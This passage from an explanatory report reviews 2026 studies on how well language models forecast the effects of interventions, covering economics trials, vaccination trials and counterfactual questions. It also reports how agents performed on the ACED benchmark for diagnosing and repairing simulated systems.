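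A simulator lets planners try an irreversible decision many times, but its builders have to assume how people will react. When Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit-scoring problem, they used real data on borrowers but had to assume a formula for how the borrowers would change their behaviour. A board's simulator would need similar assumptions about competitors who don't exist yet.

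### How well language models reason about interventions

Language models can predict the effects of many actions well. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies and asked how large the effects would be. Almost all the studies were randomised trials, and their results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. The models' stated uncertainty was also about right, with wider ranges for effects that proved harder to predict.

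Many of the real effects were small, so a forecast of zero would often have been close, but GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was about half that of always predicting zero. Vivalt didn't ask people the same questions. The trials also tested interventions that somebody had thought of, planned in detail and could try on a sample, which makes them more like the lender's experiment than the factory.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), which tests models on vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden, warns that imitating people's usual behaviour is different from predicting how they will respond to something new. It adds that models trained on large collections of experiments get much of their accuracy within groups of closely related studies. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) found six leading models far from perfect on more open-ended questions about what would have happened under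 other circumstances. They did better on science and engineering, where mechanisms are fairly stable, than on questions about society.

Agents struggle more when they must decide for themselves which action to test. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested them on simulated systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. Each agent could adjust about 25 controls and had 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. To pass, it had to recommend a repair that recovered at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

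In a companion test that stated the causal question in advance, the strongest agents answered nearly all the simpler questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at that test but almost never repaired a system. Agents that happened to run a working repair nearly always recommended it, so their main weakness was choosing what to try. When a system had two independent causes, even GPT-6 Astra found a working repair only 6% of the time.

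Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' effects at random, which made the simulations artificially hard because knowing how real greenhouses work was little help. The results compare models with each other and with scripted procedures, and don't show how human engineers would have done. The agents also had an advantage few boards have, since every experiment ran on a fresh batch of 400 units and a failed repair only used up one of their 15 attempts.
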